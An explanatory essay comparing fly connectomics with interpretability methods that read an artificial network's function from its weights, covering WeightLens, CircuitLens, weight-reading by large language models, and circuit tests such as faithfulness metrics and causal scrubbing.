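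Further along the pathway, Seung couldn't tell from the wiring whether a cell computes AND or OR, as with the made-up car unit. The cell type LC10e receives input from two types of TmY cell with different orientations. If it needs both inputs, it could detect corners or T-junctions. If either is enough, it responds to lines at either orientation. The answer depends on its threshold, which is not in the connectome. LC15, which receives input from all three TmY types, probably computes something like OR, but the evidence comes from recordings in which it responded to bars of any orientation.

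Recordings now appear to support the main prediction about Dm3. Kyllmann and Keesey write that experiments have verified it, citing work by Currier and Clandinin. An undergraduate thesis from Princeton, *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), simulates the circuit and finds that the simulated Dm3 responses closely resemble those Heng Wu of the Clark Lab had recorded in living flies. This evidence supports a claim about how Dm3 responds to orientation, but the predictions about contours and corners need separate experiments.

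Wiring has also suggested what a motif does. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two types of inhibitory neuron in the fly, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2. The first receives input from LC10a cells and inhibits LC10c cells, while the second does the reverse. This pattern suggested a switch between two channels of information about fly-sized objects. The circuit's position near neurons involved in aggression suggested that the fly's internal state controls the switch, and later experiments confirmed that aggressive behaviour depends on the switch. The mutual inhibition between the dog-head pathways in InceptionV1 looks similar but seems to sharpen a contrast. Distinguishing these two functions requires knowing what the channels carry and what happens to their outputs.

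### How well the predictions hold up

Individual successes don't show how often predictions from wiring fail. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) therefore recorded the visual responses of 43 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from connectomes. The predictions were accurate for some properties, including orientation, but surprisingly poor for others, including the size of the area to which a cell responds. A cell's few strong inputs had a disproportionate influence on its responses.

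*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), a conference abstract about the same project, reports that a sum of a cell's inputs, weighted by synapse count, describes its response poorly. Seung's method assumes such a sum. The method may still work for orientation because the shape of a strip hardly changes if some inputs count for more than their synapses suggest.

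The abstract also reports that cell types that respond similarly tend to have similar wiring, but types with similar wiring don't necessarily respond similarly. The preprint of Currier and Clandinin's article, which covered 91 cell types, claimed that responses predict wiring better than wiring predicts responses. The abstract of the final article doesn't repeat this claim, so the claim deserves less confidence than the results on orientation and size. Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations based on connectomes may provide a "sketch" of what a brain area does but aren't useful at a finer resolution.

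### The same wiring with different activity

One reason predictions fail is that circuits are often degenerate, meaning that different combinations of parameters produce the same behaviour. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a three-cell model of a circuit that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. They tried over 20 million combinations of cell properties and connection strengths. About 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals, although the strength of any one connection could differ greatly among these combinations. Parameters that reproduce a circuit's behaviour may therefore differ from those of the real circuit.

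Conversely, one wiring diagram can produce different activity. For example, LC10e's threshold is unknown, so the wiring doesn't show whether it needs both inputs to respond. Recording its response to a line at just one of the two orientations could show whether it does.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) used a large "teacher" network to stand in for the brain and gave a "student" network the same connection weights. They trained the student to produce the teacher's output by adjusting the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. Students often learned to produce this output even though their neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. When they also trained students to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the unrecorded neurons usually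 came to match too. The number of recordings needed depended more on how many independent patterns the activity contained than on network size. Their theory can also suggest which neurons would be most informative to record.

This seems to conflict with the success of Lappalainen and colleagues, who trained their models without recordings. Their fly model probably succeeded because cells of the same type shared their unknown values. A student with separate unknowns for every neuron has many more ways to reach the right output. Recordings were also needed for the fly model when its versions differed on T4c. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* (Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about models whose neurons fire in discrete spikes. Even with the best available connection data, many parameter values remain possible,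 and physiological observations have to narrow them down.

### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data would be enough for neuroscientists to understand brains. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They had a full map of its connections, could simulate it exactly, and could record from or remove any of its roughly 3,500 transistors. They used the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its "behaviours".

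Removing transistors one at a time had no effect on any game in more than 1,500 cases and stopped all three games in a similar number. A few hundred removals affected only one or two games. Transistors perform simple operations that many programs use, and a game fails if it needs one that is missing, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from these removals that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors. The activity of some transistors was also related to the brightness of the most recent pixel, although representing brightness is not the function of any of them.

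These methods revealed real regularities in the data, but not the chip's organisation into parts such as registers, which store numbers, and arithmetic units, which combine them. An engineer would start with those parts when explaining how the chip works.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. A researcher who suspected that the chip contained an adder could have designed inputs to test for one, whereas running three whole games exercises almost every part of the chip at once. The chip also uses the same general-purpose parts for every program, while many neurons have more specialised roles. But for studying artificial networks, the chip is in one respect a closer comparison than the fly, because complete data about a trained network is easy to get, and the chip shows that complete data can still leave a system's function unexplained.

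### What carries over to artificial networks

The two settings differ in what researchers can know:

| | Fly brain | Trained artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a connection | Rough estimate from synapse counts | Exact |
| Sign of a connection | Inferred, with some errors | Exact |
| How a unit combines its inputs | Partly unknown | Known formula |
| Activity | Recordings from some cell types | Every unit, on any input |
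| Ablation | Genetic tools for many cell types | Any unit or connection |
| Cell types | Supported by shape, genes and wiring | No independent evidence |
| Density | Sparse | Usually dense |
| Task | Inferred from behaviour | Known for the whole network, rarely for a part |

Much of the dispute between Seung and Movshon is irrelevant to artificial networks, because a trained network's weights and biases are known and, together with the input, determine every activation. Degeneracy in the sense of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar doesn't arise, since it comes from unknown parameters. Two networks can still do the same task in different ways, so an explanation of one may not fit the other. For any one network, the remaining difficulty is to describe what it computes in terms that people understand.

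In the experiment with handwritten digits, dense wiring hardly mattered once the copy had estimates of the connection strengths, but it remains a problem for a person who wants to follow the connections. Seung could concentrate on a few strong intermediaries between two cell types. In an artificial network whose middle layer has 300 units, there may be 300 two-step pathways from each unit in the layer before it to each unit in the layer after it, and most of them could have some effect.

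Seung's prediction that Dm3 cells detect oriented edges is much like reading a curve detector from its 5×5 grids of weights in an image classifier. As Seung points out, a cell type in the fly's eye corresponds to a channel in a convolutional network, and the map of its Tm1 inputs corresponds to a grid of weights. In both cases, the researcher already knew what the earlier units respond to. Other people had recorded from Tm1, and Seung's prediction would have been much harder to make without those recordings.

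Grouping cells by their connections also carries over to language models, and ADAG already does something similar when it clusters neurons by their causes and effects. In flies, this method revealed the third type of Dm3 cell, which completed the match to the three axes of the grid. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that connections can identify cell types that are difficult to tell apart by shape. Biologists can check such groups against genes and shape, but someone who clusters a language model's units has only their weights and activity. Kyllmann and Keesey note that even in flies, researchers could not reliably find about a third of the cell types from one connectome in another.

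Lappalainen and colleagues tested cell types without relying on genes, by merging types and checking whether the model still predicted neural activity. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and those of T5 into another, did not worsen the predictions. Merging almost all cells into one excitatory and one inhibitory type made the predictions about as poor as those from random parameters. A similar test could help choose the number of groups in a language model's circuit, which people now set by hand. A program could merge groups until the simplified circuit no longer predicted the effects of interventions.

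Constrained simulation is less necessary for artificial networks, because researchers can run the network itself. It can still show how much a particular kind of information contributes to predicting function. One could keep a network's connections and their signs, discard the sizes of its weights, retrain it, and see which activations reappear. If a motif's behaviour returned every time, its signed wiring and the task would be enough to predict it. Otherwise, any label based on the wiring pattern alone would be unreliable.

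The most useful lesson is probably to combine wiring with activity. In the mouse project, researchers recorded from the visual cortex of a living animal and then mapped the same tissue, so they could compare the connections and responses of thousands of pairs of neurons. They found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, across layers and visual areas. In artificial networks, combining the two takes almost no extra effort, and attribution graphs already multiply weights by activations. Human attention is still scarce, but careful labels for a few well-chosen units might narrow down what their neighbours do, just as measuring T4c also settled the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

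## Reading function from the weights of an artificial network

Seung had only rough synapse counts when he predicted what Dm3 cells respond to. In an artificial network, researchers have the exact value of every weight, and a program can read them all without a dataset. This could save a lot of labour, because the weights apply to every input, while a set of examples covers only the inputs someone collected. But the weights also determine responses to combinations of activations that never occur, and researchers can't tell from the weights alone which combinations those are.

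### A fixed strength for every pair of features

Transcoders make weights easier to read because they separate the part of a connection that training fixes from the part that depends on the input. For an earlier feature s and a later feature t,

influence of s on t = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of the earlier feature. The decoder vector dₛ is what that feature adds to the model's internal state when it is active, and the encoder vector eₜ is the direction in that state that the later feature responds to. If dₛ = (2, 1, 0) and eₜ = (3, −1, 4), their dot product is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, which is the connection strength and is the same for every input. The influence is this strength times aₛ, so it is 10 if the activation is 2, and 0 if the activation is 0.

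A single matrix multiplication gives the strengths for all pairs of features in two layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues observed that many of the strongest connections also appear in attribution graphs for relevant inputs. But the dot product covers only the direct route between two features. On a real input, part of the signal may travel through attention heads, and normalisation rescales the signal. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an input-dependent term for these effects.

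### Strong connections that do nothing

A strong excitatory connection is useless if the two features are never active together. Suppose that an earlier feature is active on Python code, a later one is active on cooking recipes, and the connection between them has a strength of 5. On recipes, the Python feature has an activation of 0 and contributes nothing. On code, it might have an activation of 2 and add 10 to the recipe feature's input, but if everything else adds up to −40, the total is −30 and the recipe feature stays off. A connection with a strength of only 1 matters more if it comes from an oven feature that has an activation of 3 whenever the recipe feature is active, because it adds 3 to the recipe feature's input each time.

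Ameisen and colleagues call connections like the one from the Python feature interference weights. They are a side effect of superposition, in which feature directions are only nearly at right angles, so two features can have a nonzero dot product even if the connection between them does nothing useful. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2,000, or 0.02. With 16,000 features in each of two layers, there are 256 million pairs, and the largest similarity among them would be nearly six times that by chance. A program that lists the strongest connections will therefore include some that are accidental.

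To correct for this, Ameisen and colleagues average the influence over a dataset, giving more weight to tokens on which the later feature is more active:

corrected strength = (dₛ · eₜ) × mean(aₛaₜ) / mean(aₜ)

For the Python and recipe features, the product aₛaₜ is always 0, so the corrected strength is 0. For the oven feature, the corrected strength is 1 × 3 = 3, so the ranking is now correct.

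The correction makes the result depend on the dataset again, which loses part of the advantage of using weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that the corrected strengths often differ substantially from the raw ones. The formula can also miss inhibition. If one feature suppresses another so completely that the two are never active together, the corrected strength is 0, as it is for an accidental connection. This could be a serious problem when looking for motifs. For example, the left-facing and right-facing dog-head pathways inhibit each other, and the more effective that inhibition is, the smaller its corrected strength would be.

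The size of a single weight can be a poor guide to its importance in ordinary image classifiers too. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, set weights to zero one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. The largest 10% of weights included at most about 25% of the most important 10%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Noise may explain part of this low overlap, since removing one weight barely changes accuracy and the ranking therefore rests on very small differences. The largest weights clearly mattered as a group. Some of the alterations tested cut accuracy by 45% to 80% when applied to all of them, compared with 3% to 7% for random weights. Reading the largest weights first, as Voss and colleagues did, is therefore a sensible way to start, but it could miss many individual weights that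 matter.

### Describing features without examples

Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed WeightLens, which turns connection strengths into feature descriptions without a dataset or an explainer model. They assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than most others, as measured by its z-score (how many standard deviations it is above the average).

WeightLens starts by comparing a feature's encoder vector with the model's representation of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the average match is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If "cat" scores 0.62, "cats" 0.55 and "dog" 0.25, their z-scores are 6.2, 5.5 and 2.5. The threshold is 4 for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, so "cat" and "cats" become candidates and "dog" doesn't. WeightLens also projects the decoder vector onto the output vocabulary, much as VocabProj does, to list the tokens the feature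 promotes.

The program then looks for earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, using a threshold of 3. Because it works through the layers in order, it has already tried to describe those features, and it adds their tokens to the candidates. For example, if an earlier feature for "kitten" is strongly connected to the example feature, the program adds "kitten" to the candidates.

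Finally, the program runs the model on each candidate token and keeps the tokens that activate the feature. If "cat" and "cats" activate it but "kitten" doesn't, the program drops "kitten", reduces "cats" to its dictionary form, and describes the feature as "cat". The description can also include the promoted tokens.

This last check probably removes many misleading tokens. If connection strengths followed a bell curve, about 20 of the 16,000 features in an earlier layer would exceed a z-score of 3 by chance, and each could pass on such tokens. Because of the check, WeightLens isn't based on weights alone, but running a model on a few single tokens takes far less work than searching a large dataset. WeightLens doesn't check the output tokens this way, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that these tokens may be noisy.

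For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, WeightLens produced descriptions that scored at least as well as those from methods that use examples. This saves labour because no person or language model has to read anything. But WeightLens can describe what a feature responds to only if at least one candidate token activates the feature on its own.

### Features that depend on context

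Most of the features that WeightLens does not describe probably depend on several words at once. One example is the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't". Its encoder vector may match "stop" very well, but the feature stays off when the program runs the model on "stop" alone, so the program discards the token. This is the right decision because the description "stop" would also cover bus stops, but it leaves the feature with no description.

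The information about "don't" reaches the later word through attention. For a head that moves information from position s to position t, the contribution to a feature at position t is

contribution = A[t, s] × (e · W_OV xₛ)

A[t, s] is the attention from t to s, xₛ is what the model has stored at s, and e is the feature's encoder vector. Only W_OV and e are fixed, while A[t, s] and xₛ depend on the input. If the attention to "don't" is 0.8 and the match in brackets is 5, the contribution is 4. "The bus stop is closed" contains no "don't", so this contribution is absent. The weights show that a head could carry this information, but finding out when it does requires running the model.

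CircuitLens, the companion method, therefore also uses activations. It collects them from a dataset, sorts them into 20 bins by strength, and picks 100. An activation in a bin with n members gets a weight of 1/n^0.9, which prevents weak activations from crowding out the rare strong ones. A bin with 10,000 members has a total weight of 10,000^0.1 ≈ 2.5, compared with about 1.3 for a bin with 10 members. Without this weighting, the larger bin would supply a thousand times as many examples.

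For each example, the program calculates which earlier tokens contributed through which heads, keeps the outliers, and hides the rest of the text. It also marks the output tokens the feature influenced. The explainer model then receives "don't … stop" instead of a whole paragraph, so it doesn't have to infer which earlier words mattered. In one case, this revealed that a feature responds to references to things the text has already mentioned. Someone who saw only the highlighted words might have found nothing in common among them.

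CircuitLens also groups the examples by their causes. It lists the earlier features and heads that contributed to each example and compares the lists:

similarity = number of shared contributors / number of different contributors in total

If one example has contributors A, B and C and another has A, B and D, they share two of the four distinct contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups the examples without a preset number of groups, the explainer describes each group, and a final step combines the descriptions. PRISM instead groups texts by meaning, so it could put two texts together even if the feature responded to them for different reasons.

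This comes closer to describing a computation, since each group corresponds to a different way of activating the feature. But the calculation takes the attention pattern as given, so it can show that "don't" contributed through a particular head but not why that head attended to "don't".

### Decoding logic from signs

WeightLens and CircuitLens need a transcoder, which has to be trained and may compute differently from the original model. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, try to read the original weights directly. They look mainly at whether each weight is positive, negative or zero, and search for groups of inputs with the same pattern.

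Their introductory example is a network they built by hand to compute several ANDs at once, including x₃ AND x₆, where each x is 0 or 1. Units 4 and 10 each receive x₃ and x₆ with a weight of 1 and compute max(0, x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The pair {4, 10} is the code for this feature. Someone who doesn't know what the network computes can discover this by comparing columns of the weight table, because the columns for x₃ and x₆ are identical.

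The reason for using two units becomes clear when features share them. Suppose the network also computes x₂ AND x₄, with the code {4, 7}:

| Unit | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₆ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Unit 4 is polysemantic, and its output alone is misleading. If only x₂ and x₃ are 1, it outputs 1 although neither AND is true. But units 7 and 10 both output 0, so neither code is complete, and a later unit can require both members of a code before it responds. A person can still separate the two features by comparing the columns, since those for x₃ and x₆ match, as do those for x₂ and x₄. Unit 4's dataset examples would show a confusing mixture of inputs.

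The sharing causes some errors. If x₂, x₃ and x₆ are all 1, unit 4 outputs 2. A later unit that adds units 4 and 7 and subtracts 1 would then wrongly indicate that x₂ AND x₄ is true. Such errors are less of a problem when codes have more units and little overlap, but the need for such codes limits how many features can fit into a layer.

Adler and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on Boolean formulas and found the same kind of codes much more often than expected by chance. For some of these networks, they could extract the whole computation from the weights. With larger formulas, the codes eventually no longer fit and accuracy broke down. The networks didn't seem to find another way to do the task.

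Unlike language models, the Boolean networks are small and have inputs with known meanings, and nearly all the results are for a single hidden layer. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each weight matrix into one part that decodes the previous layer's features and another that writes codes for the next layer. On their account, transcoders work because they approximate the decoding part. They describe their attempts to decode more complicated networks as limited and preliminary.

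Signs alone also don't always determine which logical function a unit computes. The made-up car unit, for example, has the same signs whether it computes AND or OR. Comparing signs can show which inputs belong together, but finding out how the network combines them requires the actual numbers.

### Training a language model to read weights

All these methods follow rules that a person wrote. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read weights for itself. They turned each row of a small transformer's weight matrices into an input for Qwen, tagged with the matrix it came from, and had Qwen predict the transformer's output. The transformers had about 2,000 parameters and sorted sequences of four tokens into ten classes. Training kept supplying new transformers, so memorising a particular one did not help.

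The language model learned to multiply a row of weights by a list of activations. Its accuracy stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 training steps, then jumped to about 92%. It never learned without the tags, because it couldn't distinguish weights from activations.

Combining several such steps was much harder. When Kabra and colleagues asked for the result of a whole MLP in one go, accuracy stuck at 45%. An MLP in a transformer adds its result to its input:

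output = h + MLP(h)

A classifier that uses only h, without the MLP's weights, is right 45.1% of the time. The language model had apparently learned this shortcut and wasn't using the weights. The researchers then split the calculation into five language model calls, one for each matrix, and used ordinary code to apply the nonlinearities and carry the results forward. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99%.

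This is good evidence that a language model can extract usable numbers from weights it has never seen. It's weaker evidence about function, because an ordinary program can simulate a transformer this small exactly without explaining what the transformer is for. The code also did the composition, which is where a circuit's computation takes place.

The researchers then trained the model to answer fixed questions about weights, such as whether a network has dead neurons. Its answers also helped to flag networks that someone had tampered with, though with many false alarms. Starting from the model that had learned to simulate made the results worse overall, because it improved answers about how information flows through attention but worsened most others. The number of inputs grows with the number of weights, and Kabra and colleagues expect the approach to become impractical beyond a few million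 parameters unless someone finds a way to compress them.

### Naming a network's task from raw numbers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, MIT, November 2026) suggests that the best general-purpose models can read weights without special training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given the 17,253 weights of a network trained to play a simple video game. With no tools and no way to run the network, Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It was also right about the other three game networks in the experiment, and about the shapes that three small image generators draw.

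*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* replicated this result. Both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, accuracy fell to chance, so the models were using the weights rather than guessing from the architecture.

But the answer is easy to see in the input layer. Each network receives a 10×10 grid with five channels, and the prompt lists what the channels represent, such as the player's position or moving objects. Each of the 500 inputs has weights to 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are in the first layer. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses three lines of Python to plot the size of the weights from each grid cell as a heatmap. For Breakout, the player's channel shows a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves,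 and for Pac-Man the heatmap shows the maze.

Training produces these pictures almost automatically. If an object never appears in a grid cell, the weights from that cell get no updates and keep their small starting values. The first layer is therefore close to a record of where objects appeared during training, and we can learn more from it about the game than about how the network plays.

To test whether Astra can recover more than this layout, the replication team trained networks on three other games, two of which it had designed itself. Astra recovered the layout every time. It found the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole game in a three-by-three grid, and when an earlier network had learned to use only six holes, it found exactly those six. It mostly missed the rules. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to choose the "do nothing" action to whack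 it. For a game in which an asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship, it never identified the ship as the source of the bullets, and it named the game Frogger in all three runs.

There was one impressive exception, in a shooting game where the player stays on the middle row and "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below. In one run out of three, Astra reasoned that these actions must do something other than move the player, because they have strong, specialised weights although the player never leaves the row. To make this inference about computation, Astra combined the input layer with the weights that choose an action, much as a person reading a circuit would.

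Astra can also fix some small networks. One controlled a simulated car that never got over an obstacle. Working from the weights and a recording of one failure, Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single attempt, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*). A good guess is less likely to produce a working edit than a correct name, but this was one edit to one network. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, concludes that language models still lack the precision to patch faults or to compress large language models without serious side effects.

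Takehi and colleagues also reported results on real language models, but those came from a different procedure. Honnibal (2026) explains in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra worked from raw numbers alone on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For every language model, it wrote Python programs. In the best-known experiment, which raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%, it could also run the model on practice problems. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, argues that this edit amounts to a known technique, which pushes a model's activations along a direction calculated from example texts. Astra therefore found out what to change largely by watching the model's activity.

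Of these results, the most relevant to circuit motifs concerns copying heads. Astra had Python and the weights of three small character-level transformers, with the input and output layers removed. Maier reports that Astra identified exactly the heads that measurements had shown to copy earlier text. It used the matrix method of Elhage and colleagues, although the prompt had not mentioned it. So a language model can choose a suitable known test and apply it to a new network without being told how. Astra was less sure what the transformers were for. It picked the right training language from three options every time, but with a confidence of only 0.48 to 0.62. In all four attempts, it could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic until it could see attention patterns.

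It seems possible to read a network's function exactly from its weights when the weights follow an explicit program. Astra had written a network that plays Breakout, with only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated that network into a short Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. A network that learned the same game by trial and error has hardly any zero weights, and nobody has shown that a language model can translate one as cleanly.

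### Structure from the weights, names from memory

A correct name can also come from the language model's prior knowledge of popular datasets. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested for this with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of each network's weights as text, with no tools or class names, and asked what images the network was trained on.

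Opus 5.5 was good at arithmetic that involves only a few numbers. From one network's weights, it worked out that training had stopped after about three updates. Many networks keep a running estimate of how much each unit's activation varies. In the software Ahmed used, the estimate starts at 1, and each update keeps 90% of the old value and adds 10% of the new measurement. If the new measurements are close to zero, three updates bring the estimate to about 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and the values in the weights were near that.

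It also inferred that one dataset was black and white, although the prompt called the images colour. If the red, green and blue channels are identical, training changes their weights by the same amounts, so any difference between the channels' weights must come from the random starting values. These lie between about −0.19 and 0.19, so no difference can exceed 0.385, and none did. The reasoning is clever but not conclusive, because two networks that Ahmed had trained briefly on colour photographs of fast food also stayed below the limit.

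The names were much less reliable. Opus 5.5 mistook the black-and-white images of Japanese characters for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. It identified the dataset for all three fast-food networks as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of vehicles and animals. A network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy contained a feature for dark green that favoured output 4. Opus 5.5 correctly linked the feature to that output, but it took the dataset for animal photographs and labelled the output "frog" instead of trees.

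A control called label permutation separates reading from remembering. In CIFAR-10's usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Opus 5.5 found these two groups in the signs of the output weights and named the dataset correctly. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The renumbered network computes exactly the same thing and is just as accurate. Someone who had traced wheels or metal surfaces through the layers to output 4 would still call it a vehicle, but someone relying on the usual order would call it a deer:

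| Output | Actual class after renumbering | Class in the usual order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Airplane | Bird |
| 4 | Automobile | Deer |
| 5 | Ship | Dog |
| 7 | Truck | Horse |

Opus 5.5 found the group at its new position, so it was reading the weights. But it said that the groups matched the standard order and described outputs 4, 5 and 7 as four-legged animals. All nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. On the network with the usual order, it had explained this limitation: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

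This is only one run, and the prompt's request for the name of a well-known dataset, if one seemed to fit, may have encouraged the mistake. Ahmed never asked Opus 5.5 to calculate a network's output for a particular image, so the evidence that it doesn't trace signals through the layers comes indirectly from its errors and its own reports that it had looked only briefly at the middle layers. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader.

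Access to code would probably help with the tracing, as it did for Kabra and colleagues, but it wouldn't necessarily supply the names. WeightLens can name a feature because the weights lead back to tokens, and Astra could recognise a paddle because the prompt identified which inputs showed the player. In the satellite network, the weights connect coloured pixels to an unlabelled output. A program could work out exactly which arrangements of green favour output 4, but someone or something would still have to recognise them as trees.

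## Testing a function that a machine has assigned

Opus 5.5 gave plausible names to the classes of the renumbered network, and Ahmed could tell that they were wrong because he had done the renumbering himself. Researchers who label an unfamiliar network don't have the correct answers to check against. They can still test a label by using it to predict something they haven't measured, though some predictions are much harder to get right by luck than others.

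### Four kinds of prediction

The easiest test is to predict which new inputs will activate a unit. Detection and clarity scores both work this way. A harder test is to predict how the output will change when researchers switch off or amplify part of the model, as in ADAG's ablations. Researchers should write this prediction down before running the experiment, because afterwards they can connect almost any change in output with a label they already believe.

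Predicting the effect of editing a weight or bias requires knowing how a unit combines its inputs. If the made-up car unit computes AND, raising its bias from −3 to −1 should let windows alone activate it, since 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who thought the unit computed OR would expect windows alone to activate it even before the edit.

The most demanding test is to write a program that does what the circuit supposedly does and compare the two. The OpenAI team did this by building its own curve detectors.

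| Test | Claim it mainly supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activity on new inputs | Response | How the unit computes its output, and whether the model uses it |
| Predict the effect of an ablation or amplification | Use | How the part works |
| Predict the effect of editing a weight | Computation | Whether the model relies on the result |
| Replace the circuit with a program | Computation, and also use if the program runs inside the model | Behaviour on inputs outside the comparison |

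### A correct label that fails an ablation test

In one version of the names task, John gives someone a drink, and GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of them near the end of the network, called name mover heads, appeared to copy the right name into the output.

To test this label, the researchers passed the model's representations of many names through each head's W_OV matrix and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. The name was among those five in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So the label correctly predicted what the heads do with names in general.

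If the model needs these heads to answer "Mary", switching them off should remove most of its preference for "Mary" over "John". But when the researchers switched off all three, the preference fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and the researchers named the eight most influential ones backup name mover heads. They suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them.

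"Copies names" is therefore a correct response claim, but the model doesn't need these heads. It does use them, since its preference for "Mary" fell sharply when the researchers changed only what the heads sent directly to the output, so that no other head could react.

The explanation of the whole circuit did better on another prediction. The circuit finds the answer by excluding the name that appears twice, so a prompt that repeats both names should cause errors. After the researchers added a sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

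### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The backup heads led Wang and colleagues to propose three criteria for a circuit. Let F be the average difference between a model's scores for the right and wrong names, M the full model, and C the circuit, with everything outside it held at average activations. K is any set of parts from the circuit, v is a single part, and the sign \ means "without":

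faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|
incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|
minimality of v = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

A circuit is faithful if the gap between it and the full model is small. It is complete if that gap stays small whichever set of parts K is removed from both. It is minimal if, for every part v in the circuit, there is at least one choice of K for which also removing v makes a large difference.

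Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism and needs only one of them. A circuit with just one copy is perfectly faithful, but it is incomplete, because removing that copy from both the circuit and the model breaks only the circuit.

In GPT-2 Small, F was 3.56 for the full model, and the gap was 0.46, or 13% of that. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads gave small incompleteness scores. There are far too many sets to test all of them, but when the researchers searched for especially bad ones, they found an incompleteness of 3.09, so the circuit was still missing something important. Every part passed the minimality test, though some changed F by only about 1% of its original value.

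A simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but random removals showed that it was much less complete. Comparing the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured the one that leaves out more of the mechanism.

A program can calculate all three criteria without information about what any head does. The criteria test whether the circuit contains the right parts, but swapping all the heads' labels would not change any score.

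### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that does depend on the labels. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network. A program then replaces activations in every way that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true.

The program picks an input and works backwards from the output. For each part that the hypothesis explains, it randomly chooses another input for which the hypothesis gives the same value, and uses the activation from that input instead. It then does the same for the parts that feed into that part. If a part is unimportant under the hypothesis, the program can use its activation from any input. A single run may combine activations from dozens of inputs.

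This test can distinguish AND from OR in the car unit. If the hypothesis is AND, an image with only windows and an image with neither windows nor wheels both count as "false", so the program may swap their activations. With a bias of −3, both activations are 0 and the swap changes nothing. With a bias of −1, the unit outputs 1 for windows alone and 0 for neither, so the swap changes what later layers receive. The dataset must contain images with only one of the two features, or the program can't make this swap.

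The result is a single number based on the loss L, which measures how bad the model's predictions are:

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_shuffled is the loss when the right answers are in random order. A score of 100% means the replacements did no harm on average.

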